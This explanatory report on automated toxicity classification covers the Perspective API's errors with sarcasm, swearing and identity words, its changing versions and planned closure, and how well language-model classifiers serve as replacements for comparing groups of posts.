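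Jigsaw partly addressed the problem with swearing by offering a severe toxicity score, which responds to very toxic comments and is less sensitive to friendly curses. Discourse, a forum program with a Perspective plug-in, gives the example of a man telling a friend that he "f\*\*\*\*\*g" loves him. At the plug-in's default threshold, the standard toxicity score flagged the post and the severe score did not. The severe score suits moderators who want fewer false alarms, but it doesn't help with sarcasm and probably misses mild insults too, so a comparison that relies on it measures only the worst abuse.

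### A benchmark of polite attacks and harmless swearing

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested the 2022 model for both errors. They wrote a set of 250 short English examples in ten categories, called SASS (Selected Adversarial SemanticS). Eight categories, including sarcasm, contain harmful remarks that are easy to miss. One contains harmless sentences meant to trigger false alarms, and the other contains neutral sentences.

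| Category | Average human score | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 66.5% | 33.7% |
| Stereotyping | 81.4% | 31.7% |
| Classism | 78.7% | 19.3% |
| Sexual harassment | 80.0% | 21.9% |
| Neutral | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Harmless, meant to trigger false alarms | 5.4% | 80.9% |

One of the sarcastic items reads "No one should live without water, electricity and schooling. Except for poor people." Perspective scored it at 10.8 percent, about the same as an average neutral sentence. It scored "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" at 67.2 percent. Eighteen of the harmless items contain swear words, and Perspective scored all of them above 50 percent.

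These figures are not error rates, because Piedras and colleagues used Perspective to help choose the items. For 15 of the 25 items in each category, they tested candidates on Perspective first, and for the harmful categories they kept only those that scored below 0.5. They then used what they had learned to write the other ten. A low average on sarcasm is partly a result of that selection. The "human" scores are the three authors' own. They rated the items without seeing each other's scores, but they had agreed to assume that the writer meant harm and that the context made things worse. Ordinary readers, who make no such assumption, would probably have rated the sarcastic items lower.

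How much the selection matters is clear from the authors' second test, on 1,000 random tweets from an existing hate speech benchmark. Perspective caught 62 percent of the hateful tweets there, with a precision of 40 percent. On SASS it caught 5 percent of the items that the authors judged toxic, and its precision was 26 percent. (These are counts above 0.5, and 34 of the SASS items scored that high.)

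SASS is still useful for showing how the scores are ordered. Harmless items in the false-alarm category scored, on average, more than twice as high as sarcastic attacks. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A threshold of 0.8 leaves some of the friendly swearing unflagged but misses nearly every sarcastic remark, while 0.3 catches more of the sarcasm but also flags the swearing. If one group is sarcastic and the other swears among friends, any threshold will favour one of them.

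Perspective gave sarcasm the highest average score of the eight harmful categories, and the gap from the authors' scores was smaller than in any other category. It did worse on politely worded contempt for poor people and women. The remarks that Perspective misses are those without abusive words, whether or not they are ironic. Hede and colleagues likewise blamed both sarcasm and highbrow language for the uncivil passages it missed on American television.

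### Where readers and Perspective disagreed most

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same errors in real comments, which were not written to trick Perspective. They took the 100 comments that Perspective scored furthest above the raters' scores and the 100 it scored furthest below. Two coders sorted each set by theme.

Of the 100 overrated comments, 82 percent contained profanity that the raters did not find toxic. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although all five raters called it not at all toxic. Another 6 percent were simply negative, such as "Song sucks", and 4 percent used a negative word for emphasis, as in a post that called a "stupid tongue" the cutest thing. These 100 comments were the most extreme disagreements, so the share containing profanity may differ among all of Perspective's false positives, but swearing is clearly the main source of its worst overestimates.

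Among the 100 comments that Perspective underrated, 39 percent were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people and 17 percent were political messages that the raters found toxic. Adult content made up 11 percent and threats of violence or rape 9 percent. One political tweet, in capitals, called the Republican Party a bunch of clowns. The raters gave it an average score of 0.75, but Perspective gave it 0.48, just under the lowest threshold researchers commonly use.

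Sarcasm does not appear among these themes, but that does not show that Perspective handles it well. Like Perspective, the raters saw each comment without its thread, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this made it harder to tell a toxic comment from a sarcastic or joking one. If the raters mistook a sneer for praise and Perspective gave it a low score, the two agreed, so the comment was not counted as a disagreement. Testing how well a tool handles sarcasm requires raters who can see the conversation.

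The raters also disagreed with each other. Only 15 percent of the comments got the same rating from all five. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each characteristic of a rater changed the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the others held constant. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

| Rater | Compared with | Odds of calling a comment toxic |
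|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | About 1.23 times |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 times |

These differences are sizeable. If non-religious raters called 30 percent of a set of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.84 implies that otherwise similar very religious raters would call about 44 percent toxic. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals and conservatives. Very religious raters were also more likely to label a toxic comment as profanity, so part of the difference may come from how people view swearing.

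A claim that one group is more toxic than another therefore depends on whose judgements Perspective was trained to imitate. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw has not documented who its workers were, so outsiders cannot tell whether workers of a different age or religion would have rated swearing less harshly. Kumar and colleagues also tested custom thresholds. Setting a personal threshold for each rater raised Perspective's average accuracy at predicting which comments that rater did not want to see from 0.37 to 0.68. Setting one for each demographic group improved accuracy by about a fifth at most. People's views of rudeness evidently vary more between individuals than between broad demographic groups.

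Kumar and colleagues concluded that Perspective is better suited to ranking comments or informing moderators than to filtering comments outright, and cautioned against using it unmodified to measure toxicity. Perspective's poor results on congressional tweets support that caution.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded insults change and a fixed model gradually becomes out of date. But users could not request an earlier version, and Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, where it said it could not announce every one. The same sentence could therefore score 0.75 one month and 0.6 the next, with no explanation in the API's response.

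Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores changed between versions. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the models continue them offensively. The set was released with Perspective scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent.

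Rescoring language models' earlier output with the new Perspective also lowered their toxicity scores. In Pozzobon's summary of the study, GPT-3's published toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75, and rescoring the same output gave 0.62. A company that scored its new model with the new Perspective and compared the result with GPT-3's old figure would have mistaken Google's change to Perspective for an improvement in its model.

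The retraining also affected comparisons within a single project. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, ranked 37 language models and added new ones as they appeared, so its toxicity scores came from different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' output at once, about six months after HELM began, the order changed. One OpenAI model moved from 34th to 23rd, where a lower number means less toxic.

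API updates can also distort comparisons between groups of people. Wu and Resnick's estimates for three platforms dropped together in May 2022, so the platforms could still be compared with one another. But if a researcher had scored one party's tweets in March 2022 and the other party's in September, the second party would have looked politer even if both had written identical tweets. To avoid this, the researcher has to score both groups at the same time, mixing their posts in random order so that an update halfway through affects both equally. Pozzobon also recommends publishing the date of scoring and keeping a fixed set of texts to rescore whenever new material arrives. If the scores of the fixed set change, the old material needs rescoring too.

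Retraining also means that each test result strictly applies only to the version tested. Motherboard's 98 percent came from the first public version, Kumar and colleagues used a version from around 2020, and Piedras and colleagues tested the character-level model. Still, all three found that harmless swearing scored high, even though the architecture changed completely at least once across these versions. This suggests that the ratings and the missing context cause the high scores more than the type of network does.

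### The closure and what remains

Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the Perspective API project. Google's Jigsaw unit will shut it down at the end of December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. Its stated reasons are that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Researchers relied on Perspective for much more than measuring online discourse. Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it.

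Perspective became so common because it was free, answered in a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Jigsaw also published model descriptions, guidance on thresholds, training data and some of its own failures, which is more than most companies do. The alternatives were often worse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test on a representative day of Twitter posts in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still beat the models that academics had built. They also point out, fairly, that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw let people look for them, and that closed competitors may be no better.

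Some of those 241 papers trained a new classifier on Perspective's scores, then judged it by how well it agreed with Perspective. A classifier that copied Perspective's error on friendly swearing would score better for it. A similar problem arises when researchers use a second tool to confirm a group difference. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for its public competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". If Perspective and Detoxify both rate one group as ruder, their agreement adds little evidence, because both were trained on the same kind of ratings.

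To preserve a record of Perspective's output, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. The archive holds all six scores for each text and the time of each request, which is the closest available substitute for a version number. It contains identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to fetch the originals, some of which may have disappeared. Many of the datasets have human labels, so researchers can still calculate Perspective's error rates on them after the service closes.

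Those error rates will describe the version that was running in the summer of 2026. They can't show how a 2019 study went wrong, because nobody can run the 2019 version. Researchers who kept the posts and individual scores from an older study can still have people judge a sample of the posts next year, then compare those judgements with the saved scores to find out how often Perspective misjudged each group. Averages alone are not enough for this check. Researchers who kept the posts but not the scores have until the end of December to score them again, but they will be checking the current model, which may differ from the one behind their published result.

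## Whether language models read sarcasm and offence better

With Perspective closing, researchers have three practical replacements: a language-model classifier, which is a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o that labels each post according to written instructions; a moderation model, which its developer has trained specifically to flag harmful text; and Detoxify, a smaller free classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Language models can use far more information than the older tools and usually miss fewer attacks. But several flag many harmless posts, and their errors vary between groups and between model versions.

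### How a prompted classifier works

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and usually trained further to follow instructions. To use one as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt containing a definition, the permitted labels and one post. A short script extracts the label from the model's continuation, then sends the next post with the same instructions. Changing the definition takes a few minutes, whereas changing it for Perspective would have required new ratings and retraining.

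Language models sometimes give answers that don't match any permitted label. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 texts and got 29 unusable answers, few enough that people could label those texts by hand. Researchers should still count the unusable answers for each group, since dropping them can skew a comparison if one group's posts produce more of them.

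VADER and Perspective receive only the post. A language model's prompt can also include the study's definition of offence, so that the model and the human coders use the same definition. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation*, González-Bustamante (2024) gave five human coders and fifteen language models the same definition of toxicity.

A prompt can also include the conversation. The sarcasm prompt in Gole and Miranskyy (2025), *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, has a slot for the thread. In their sample thread, one person loved watching the president debate and another can't wait for the next event. The reply, "Oh, the suspense is killing me!", would look like sincere excitement without the thread. González-Bustamante cites a 2023 study by Roy and colleagues in which details such as context or the target of a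 remark improved hate speech detection by 20 to 30 percent.

The prompt can also describe the relationship between the speakers. If it describes them as old friends, the model can use that to label "You jammy bastard" as harmless.

Many published tests use none of this. The sarcasm prompt in *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, contains only the sentence and two labels. Scores from such tests measure how well a model guesses from little information, so a fuller prompt may raise them.

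### A prompt for hostile sarcasm

The prompt in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines sarcasm as "remarks that clearly mean the opposite of what they say", made to hurt someone or to criticise with humour. This definition can miss insults that may be literally true, such as "I see you gave this your usual amount of thought". The prompt below therefore defines hostile sarcasm by its polite wording and hostile purpose.

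> Label one social media post, marked REPLY. Use the setting and the thread to work out what the reply means. Do not label the thread itself.
>
> Hostile sarcasm is an attack on a person or group, worded politely, neutrally or as praise. The target can be the person addressed or somebody else.
>
> These are not hostile sarcasm: sincere praise; teasing that both people treat as friendly; sarcasm about the weather, a machine or bad luck, with no person or group as its target; a sarcastic remark that the writer quotes in order to object to it.
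>
> Slang, dialect and swearing are not evidence of hostility in themselves.
>
> First write one sentence stating what the writer means. Then write one label on a new line: HOSTILE SARCASM, OPEN INSULT, NEITHER or CANNOT TELL. Use CANNOT TELL if the answer depends on facts that are missing here.
>
> SETTING: {where the post appeared, and whether the people know each other}
>
> THREAD: {earlier posts, oldest first}
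>
> REPLY: {the post to label}

Asking for a sentence about meaning has the model interpret a post before judging it, as Metin and Keküllüoğlu had their human annotators do. The fourth label, CANNOT TELL, resembles one in *Nek Minit* (2025), a study of sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, which let the model answer that it needed more context. If the model gives this label to a third of one group's posts and a tenth of the other's, it does not understand the two groups' posts equally well, and the researcher should report that alongside the result.

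The setting line can bias the comparison if the researcher knows who is friends with whom in one group but not in the other, because the model will label fewer mock insults as offensive in the first group. Both groups need the same kind of information. The line should also leave out the writer's ethnicity, party or sex when that is what separates the groups, since the model might otherwise label the post by the writer's group rather than by its content.

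### Sarcasm tests

GPT-3, the 2020 model, could not detect sarcasm. Gole and Miranskyy tested it and its successors on 3,406 political comments from Reddit, half of them sarcastic, using the commenters' own "/s" tags as the correct answers. The largest GPT-3 model answered neither "yes" nor "no" for 95 percent of the comments, and when the researchers forced it to choose, it was right 51 percent of the time.

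The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 70 percent of the time on this collection, while individual people averaged 83 percent in an earlier study. According to *iSarcasm* (2019), one reason people make mistakes is that readers from a different background may not perceive the sarcasm an author intended. A study of offence has to decide whether to label comments by the author's intention or the reader's understanding, and write the hand-labelling instructions to match.

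Newer models have had mixed results on MUStARD++, a collection of television dialogue. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sarcastic lines and the F1 for the rest, and random guessing gets about 50 percent. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o scored 67.5 percent. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), the best model without special training, Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, scored 63.1 percent. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of program, scored 70.1 percent after training on labelled examples. A language model less than a quarter of Qwen's size scored higher than both after training for the task.

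A single score can hide a model's strong tendency to label posts as sarcastic. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) tests sarcasm detection on posts that combine text with images. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, had a sensitivity of 97 percent and a precision of 59 percent, for an F1 of 74 percent. These figures and its accuracy of 71 percent imply that it labelled about 47 percent of the non-sarcastic posts as sarcastic.

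At that error rate, false positives would far outnumber correct detections in an ordinary collection of posts. If 50 posts in 1,000 were sarcastic, GPT-4V would correctly label 48 of them and wrongly label about 450 others, so only one in ten of the posts it called sarcastic would be. It would also label as sarcastic nearly half the posts from a group that is never sarcastic.

None of these tests covers the strongest models available in late 2026, which are probably better at sarcasm. Researchers who use these models should still check the false-positive rate on the posts they are studying, since a high F1 does not rule out the problem GPT-4V had.

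### Rudeness and hate against hand labels

Language models have been better than Perspective at detecting veiled attacks since GPT-3. Piedras and colleagues wrote SASS, a set of polite attacks and harmless swearing, to defeat Perspective. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 caught 52 percent of the harmful items, while Perspective caught 5 percent. GPT-3 was only slightly better than Perspective on friendly swearing, flagging 83 percent of the harmless sentences with swear words where Perspective flagged all of them.

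González-Bustamante compared later models with Perspective on 1,000 Spanish-language tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile. Two coders labelled each tweet and agreed almost perfectly. By their labels, about 53 percent of the tweets were toxic. The table gives each tool's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the share of tweets it flagged. The last two are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

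| Classifier | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.70 | 54% | 0% | 29% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.55 | 80% | 2% | 44% |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral (open-weight) | 81% | 15% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 41% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | almost 100% | 71% | 87% |

GPT-4o had the second-highest F1, behind Perspective at 0.55. It missed almost no toxic content, which suits a moderator who can dismiss false alarms, but it was poor for measurement because it overstated the toxic share by 19 percentage points. Nous Hermes came within about 3 points of the true share, mostly because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

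These false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on a normal timeline, because González-Bustamante drew equal numbers of tweets from each fifth of Perspective's score range, so the sample has unusually many borderline tweets. Even so, language models given the same definition in the prompt flagged anywhere from 51 to 87 percent of the tweets, which shows that a written definition does not determine how strictly a model applies it.

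More recently, Becker and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's hate speech labels with existing human labels on texts that other language models had written about 34 identity groups. GPT-5-mini had a sensitivity of 92 percent and a precision of 82 percent. Most of its errors were again false alarms. It called 748 harmless texts (about 18 percent of them) hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its F1 of 0.865 was practically the same as the 0.864 of TweetHate, a conventional classifier already trained on hate speech. Posts by real people may be harder or easier to label than these machine-written texts.

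### Errors that differ between groups

Becker and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini's F1 depended on whom the text was about, ranging from 0.96 for Christians and 0.92 for men to 0.76 for Black people and 0.75 for Asian people. F1 rises with the share of hateful texts, so some of this gap could come from the mix of texts rather than from the model. If the model does cause part of the gap, it affects any comparison in which one group talks about race more than the other.

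Dialect also matters. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain, and had a native speaker of each variety label them for sentiment and sarcasm. They then trained nine models on these labels, from older networks such as BERT to language models such as Mistral and Qwen. The scores are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all nine models.

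| | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment of Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Share of Reddit comments labelled sarcastic | 42% | 13% | 22% |

Sarcasm scores are low for all three varieties and differ only modestly between them. The sentiment scores for reviews differ far more. A company that compared the satisfaction of its Indian and Australian customers would be using a much less accurate measure for the Indian customers, even if no one had been sarcastic.

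Srirag and colleagues looked for an explanation in the errors of Mistral, which did best overall. They counted 97 dialect features in 90 misclassified Indian texts, compared with 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. That is suggestive, but they did not count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly. If Indian English texts usually have about one such feature each, the count is weak evidence that these features caused the errors.

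The human labels are also uncertain. When a second annotator relabelled 50 texts from each variety, Cohen's kappa for sarcasm was 0.47 for Australian, 0.51 for Indian and 0.63 for British English, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One person per country decided what counted as sarcasm, so it is unclear whether Australians on Reddit really are three times as sarcastic as Indians. The Australian annotator may have labelled texts as sarcastic more readily, and the forums covered different topics, including Australian politics and Bollywood gossip.

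Further training Mistral on sarcasm from one country's language variety improved its score for that variety and lowered it for the others. A researcher who trains a classifier on group A's posts and applies it to group B should therefore expect its error rates to differ between the two groups.

Other studies have found that the writer's apparent identity changes a model's answer. One of BESSTIE's creators, writing for the Australian research centre ADM+S, reported a survey finding that language models are more likely to call a text hateful if it is in African-American English. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, either by stating it or by using dialect, and some of the models' hate labels flipped. The flip rate varied by ethnicity and was lower for larger models. Anyone can repeat this check by swapping the names or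 dialect markers in a hundred of their own posts and rerunning the prompt.

### How far the systems disagree

Different systems often classify the same sentence differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven of them: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. According to The University Network's *Divergence in AI Models’ Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study*, they used 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, with both neutral terms and slurs. Artificial sentences are unlike real posts, but they let a researcher change the group while keeping everything else the same. Fasching and Lelkes concluded that the systems differ systematically in what they classify as harmful, and that these differences depend on the group.

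One test sentence described all members of a group as great people, but used a slur for the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful despite the praise, the Annenberg School for Communication reported, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Either answer is defensible, so a study's definition should specify which one counts as correct. If one group has reclaimed a slur and uses it among friends, the choice between these systems could determine which group looks more hateful.

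The comparison shows that two studies of the same posts can reach different results if they use different systems. It did not include human judgements, so it does not show which system is right.

The wording of the prompt also affects the labels. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), researchers told four models to take on different personality types before labelling hate speech. Both the personality and the choice of model changed the labels significantly. This is a reason to avoid instructions like "you are a sensitive content moderator", which may also alter how strictly a model labels.

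### How the choice of model changes a study's conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence on this point. It used 18 language models, with several prompts each, to label texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science, including hate speech, politeness and political ideology. This produced 13 million labels. The study then tested 2,361 comparisons, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, first with the human labels and then with the models' labels.

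GPT-4o's labels often led to different conclusions than the human labels did. They showed a significant difference between two groups in 26 percent of cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. With both situations weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion 31 percent of the time. The smallest models' labels did so about 50 percent of the time, hardly better than random labels, at 53 percent.

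Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", which can be accidental or deliberate. In the deliberate kind, a researcher would try many models and prompts and publish the result from whichever combination gave the desired answer. At least one of the combinations that Baumann and colleagues tried produced a false difference in 94 percent of the comparisons where none existed, and reversed the real difference in 68 percent of the comparisons where there was one.

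The figures for manipulation are less alarming than they sound, because they come from trying close to 100 combinations per task. Even if each combination had only the usual 5 percent chance of a false positive, independently of the others, at least one would almost certainly find a difference. GPT-4o's 26 percent false positive rate is more worrying, because an honest researcher who picks one good model and one sensible prompt should see a rate of about 5 percent.

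That number has a weakness too, because Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong even if the human labels gave a p-value of 0.04 and the model's gave 0.06, which are almost the same result. Errors were most common near the 0.05 cut-off, but they also occurred when the human labels showed a clear difference. The study also made the task look easier than it usually is by removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which are the texts where sarcasm would cause the most trouble.

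Accurate models could still give wrong conclusions when comparing two groups. On one task, some models reached an F1 of 0.93 but gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Accuracy averages over all the posts, so it can be high even when the errors fall unequally on the two groups and distort the comparison.

Whether a prompt contained examples or detailed instructions accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in risk that the statistical model explained. No style of prompt was reliably safer, though rewording a prompt could change a particular result.

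Baumann and colleagues found a false difference about 10 percent of the time when they used 100 randomly chosen texts labelled by people and no model, compared with 30 to 38 percent when they used uncorrected model labels. However, 100 texts are too few to detect most real differences. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20 percent, lower than for any method that used a model.

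### Choosing a replacement

The main trade-off is between a tool that fits the study's definition and one that will give the same answer next year. Gole and Miranskyy tested releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, on the same Reddit comments with the same prompt. The March 2023 release had an F1 of 0.65, the June release 0.002 and the November release 0.61. The June release labelled almost nothing as sarcastic, so a researcher could not compare a group scored in May with one scored in July. Perspective's updates caused the same problem.

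Open-weight models avoid that problem because anyone can download a copy, run it on their own computer and keep it. The table summarises the options. Its details of the moderation models and Detoxify come from Hartmann and colleagues.

| Tool | Who defines offence | Can the researcher keep the version? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight language model | The researcher, in the prompt | Yes | Needs suitable hardware, and small models do worse |
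| Commercial language model | The researcher, in the prompt | Only while the company offers it | The company can change or withdraw it |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma (open-weight moderation models) | The researcher, in a written policy | Yes | Results depend on the policy's wording, which studies rarely track |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, in thirteen fixed categories | No, the model behind "latest" may change | Cannot adopt the study's definition |
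| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its ratings | Yes | Scores friendly swearing as toxic, and covers only seven languages |

When either group may be sarcastic, the best starting point for comparing them is an open-weight language model, with the thread and the study's definition in the prompt. The researcher should fix the model, prompt and settings before seeing the groups' results, then run two or three other models and report every result. If the difference between the groups changes direction from one model to the next, the researcher can't use the classifiers to settle the question. A larger commercial model makes sense if it clearly does better on hand-labelled posts from both groups, provided the researcher uses a dated version and scores everything at once.

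A project that will track the same forums for years should put stability first by keeping a stored copy of an open-weight model and an unchanged prompt, even if better models come out. To switch models, the team can rescore the old posts with the new one.

Detoxify and the moderation services suit tasks closer to what they were built for, such as sorting a queue for a human moderator or finding openly abusive posts in a large English-language collection. Detoxify can also roughly estimate Perspective scores, but its scores can't be used to extend an old Perspective series. It is a poor choice for comparing groups if one of them swears among friends.

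Developers' published accuracy scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they are not evidence that a model will work for a particular comparison, because the developer tested it on different posts and usually with a different definition of what is being measured. The deciding test is each tool's sensitivity and false-positive rate on hand-labelled posts from each group.

Some studies need no classifier. Trained coders can read about a thousand posts in a few days. González-Bustamante's team spent 7.2 hours labelling 1,000 tweets and 1.2 hours reviewing them. When a dataset has thousands of posts without their threads, a language model can't use the surrounding conversation, which is one of its main advantages. A smaller random sample whose threads the researcher can recover may then answer the question better than a label on every post.

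## Which groups are scored too high or too low

Perspective and similar classifiers tend to score posts too high if they mention being gay or Black, are written in African-American English or German, or contain friendly insults among drag queens. They tend to score polite or coded hostility towards minorities too low. Researchers call this unintended bias, meaning that text by or about a group scores higher or lower for reasons unrelated to how offensive it is.

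Some of these biases depend on who is writing and others on what the post is about. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of every post that contains "gay", it does so both when gay people mention their partners and when people complain about gay people. The more two groups differ in how often they use the word, the more this distorts a comparison between them.

### Identity words

The best-known examples date from August 2017, when people typed short sentences about themselves into Perspective's public demo page. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists scores from that month.

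| Word added before "man" or "woman" | Score for "I am a … man" | Score for "I am a … woman" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| White | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the two sentences with no added word would count as harmless. Any mention of race raised the score sharply. Adding "white" to "I am a man" raised its score by 0.46, and adding "black" raised it by 0.60. ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* also reported that "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4 percent and that names less common among white Americans scored higher.

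Jigsaw said at the time that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time". In Roberts (2017), *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, an unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw explained that comments containing such phrases often also contained swearing or abuse. Google later published Jigsaw's diagnosis in *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page for programmers. Jigsaw had checked its raters' labels for accuracy before the complaints. When it audited the training data again, it found that most comments with words for race, religion or gender were toxic, and that the raters had labelled them correctly. The data had too few harmless comments with those words for the model to learn that the words were neutral.

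*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2017) gives figures for 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but 0.5 percent of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" must have been. The same arithmetic gives roughly 38 percent for "homosexual", 19 percent for "muslim" and 11 percent for "black", which is barely above the overall rate. Jigsaw's diagnosis therefore fits "gay" well but does not explain why "I am a black man" scored 0.80. Length may be part of the explanation, because toxic comments tend to be short and a five-word sentence may have resembled the worst comments that mention race. Jigsaw may also have trained Perspective on other data.

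Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. For the words with the largest imbalance, they added passages until the toxic share of comments with that word matched the share in the whole collection, at each comment length. They did not pay anyone to label the passages, because encyclopedia articles are rarely toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found 99.5 percent harmless. For comparison, they trained a second model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained every model ten times to average out random variation between runs.

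The test set was 77,000 sentences made by putting identity words into templates, half of them harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and half toxic ("___ people are gross and universally terrible"). The main measure adds up the distances between each word's false-positive rate and the overall rate. If the overall rate is 10 percent, a word with a rate of 40 percent adds 30 points and a word with a rate of 5 percent adds 5. This sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. The repaired model ranked ordinary comments as well as the original did, but more than two thirds of the unevenness remained, and the repair can only help with words that a developer thinks to list.

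Rebalancing the training data can make a comparison between groups worse. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained classifiers on comments from Civil Comments, first as they were and then with equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. Before rebalancing, their logistic regression model, one of the simplest, had a false-positive rate of 3 percent on comments that mentioned an identity and 1 percent on the rest. After rebalancing, the rates were 10 and 6 percent. The ratio between the two rates improved, but the gap doubled from 2 points to 4, and the difference between groups' flagged shares depends on the gap.

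### Three measures that need no threshold

Dixon and colleagues had to choose a threshold before they could count false positives. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes three measures that don't need one. All three use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The measures differ in where the toxic and the harmless comments come from, which can be the subgroup (comments that mention a particular identity) or the background (all other comments).

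In the invented examples below, each measure compares two harmless comments with two toxic ones. One of the four pairs is in the wrong order, so each AUC is 0.75.

| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About gay people: 0.5, 0.9 | About gay people: 0.8, 0.95 | The classifier confuses abuse of the group with harmless talk about it |
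| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | About gay people: 0.5, 0.7 | About other things: 0.6, 0.8 | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About other things: 0.1, 0.3 | About gay people: 0.2, 0.9 | Abuse of the group scores too low |

In BPSN, "positive" means toxic. The example shows why changing the threshold can't fix a biased classifier. A threshold of 0.55 catches both toxic comments but also flags the harmless one, which scores 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.75 avoids flagging the harmless comment but misses the toxic one that scores 0.6.

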